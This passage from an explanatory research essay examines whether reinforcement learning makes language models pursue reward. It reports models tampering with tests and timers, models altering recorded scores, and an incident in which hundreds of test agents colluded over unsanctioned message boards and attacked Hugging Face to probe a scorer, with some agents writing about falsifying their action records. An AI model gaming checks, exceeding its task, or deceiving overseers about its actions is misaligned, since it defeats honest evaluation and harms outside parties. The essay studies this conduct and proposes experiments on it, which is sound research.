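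Training a model to hack had a similar effect. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce two models that tampered with their tests. In the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, switching the grader's preference shifted the use of one coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the specific hacks these models had learned, so the models had apparently learned something more general, at least about coding.

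These are relative measurements on altered copies of the models. The tasks were mostly short programs, the main trend comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked. *Shallow Beliefs* used the same kind of training and found that the new belief did not have the expected effect. So if training a model on documents about a grader doesn't change its behaviour, the documents may simply have failed to instil the belief. A large shift in behaviour, like the late checkpoint's, is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

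Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings about Claude Fable 5. Probes of its internal activity could distinguish environments that were easy to hack from those that were not. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. CoinRun's critic failed a similar test of whether changing something inside the network changes its behaviour. But a model can represent a grader without estimating its own score, and it can use information about a grader without wanting the grader's approval.

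### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents (language models that can run commands and use tools) on computer security tasks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that these agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and stealing answers seems to have mattered less to them.

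The agents had found a way to produce answers without doing the tasks as intended. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. EHO Musings, a newsletter, quotes OpenAI as calling the episode "a failed metagame" that did not improve the agents' evaluation scores.

A literal reading of the task explains this poorly, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They also seem unlikely to have been repeating a specific rewarded act, unless training had somehow rewarded attacks on other companies. Their plans depended on what they believed about a scorer, as one would expect of a system that pursues its score, although the belief was false. METR also found that, in the cases it saw, agents that wrote about falsifying the records of their own actions wanted to fool the automated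 scorer, not people.

Other details fit less well. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the other agents. A model that cared only about reward on its own episode, the first of Mallen's types, would have had no reason to volunteer. Agents who recruited others for these experiments sometimes argued that the volunteer had no score left to lose. If so, the volunteer gave up little by helping. But METR also describes a general inclination to help "peers". Training may have rewarded cooperation, or the agents may have been imitating how people behave in a team.

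OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR analysed only those that had joined the exchange of messages, so its findings may not describe a typical agent. It also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to sort through the records. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards, so some of the behaviour may have been habits learned in training.

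### Turner's reply

In 2022, Turner predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce models that value reward for its own sake. People later asked him whether the growing number of reports of reward hacking had proved him wrong. In December 2025, he answered that they had not, because "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into a program. In reward optimisation, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. Turner had predicted only that reward optimisation would not become a model's main aim, and he argued that almost all the reward hacking observed so far was specification gaming.

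His main evidence was an experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude by small steps towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%.

Turner also argued that a model's written reasoning can't settle the question, because the same sentence can have several explanations. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward, either as a means to some other end or for its own sake.

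Khursheed and colleagues provide some support for this. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for answering harmful requests in a particular format. The original model and one trained on the constitution ended up answering such requests about equally often. But the constitution-trained model argued that its rules didn't apply before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. The same kind of reward had taught both models much the same behaviour, but they gave very different reasons for it.

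One reader replied that models like o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", and sometimes find new ways to do it that training never rewarded. The task as they treat it is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant, since it can include tampering with tests. On this view, such models may be partly what Mallen calls fitness-seekers, though not pure reward optimisers, and the risks are not very different.

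Another objection concerned a model that had to make a program run faster and changed the timer so that it always showed zero. This is reward optimisation if the timer counts as part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer only supplies a measurement to that function. The reader who raised the case doubted that the distinction was natural. Turner's distinction works best where the task is clearly separate from the machinery that scores it, which is often not the case in coding environments.

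Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a network would form its goals before it knew anything about reward, but language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still predicts that reward optimisation won't arise spontaneously. His prediction would be wrong if standard training led a model to meet his 2022 test, which is choosing reward over finishing the task, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The model would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself.

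The late o3 checkpoint comes closer to this than one might expect. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it kept its promise 91% of the time, giving up the task for what it believed the grader would reward. But a model might also keep promises for their own sake, and the documents had made honesty more prominent for both copies. The model also didn't interfere with any reward signal. IBM Research's models did alter a recorded score, but their training had rewarded them for doing so.

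### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The evidence supports only the claim that some models' beliefs about the grader affect their behaviour, and that reinforcement learning can make this effect much larger. The clearest results come from intermediate checkpoints without safety training and from models that learned to hack, so they don't show how strong the effect is in released models. They also don't show whether the models want the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include models that want approval only as a means to something else.

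To separate the four explanations, researchers would have to vary the prompt, the believed grader and the training text independently. In the sorting example, they could:

1. Pretrain two models on the same text, but remove accounts of cheating and of reward-seeking AI from one of the two sets.
2. Give both models the same reinforcement learning, with some opportunities to hack.
3. Use contrasting documents to teach one copy of each model that the grader counts passing tests, and another copy that an expert reads the code.
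4. Ask every copy either to make all the tests pass or to sort correctly even if a test fails.
5. Use new tasks in which the only way to cheat is unlike anything that earned reward in training.

If narrow habits are the cause, there should be little cheating in the fifth step, whatever the prompt or the grader. If imitation is the cause, the model that never read about cheating should cheat much less than the other. The pattern of cheating would distinguish the other two explanations. If, for example, the copies cheat 80% of the time when they believe that the grader counts tests and 10% when they believe that an expert reads the code, whatever the prompt asks, they are following the score. If the rates are instead 80% with one prompt and 10% with the other, whichever grader the copies expect, they are following the task as stated. A mixture of causes would give a pattern in between.

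A final test could give a model Turner's choice between finishing a task for no reward and raising the recorded reward without finishing the task. This would help to distinguish a model that acts to satisfy its grader from one that acts to raise the recorded reward.

Even this experiment couldn't distinguish every habit from every goal. Training could have reinforced a general habit of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it, and a model with that habit would be expected to behave the same way as one pursuing the score. Pretraining the two models would be the main expense. Small models would be cheap to pretrain, but they may not understand graders well enough to pursue a score.
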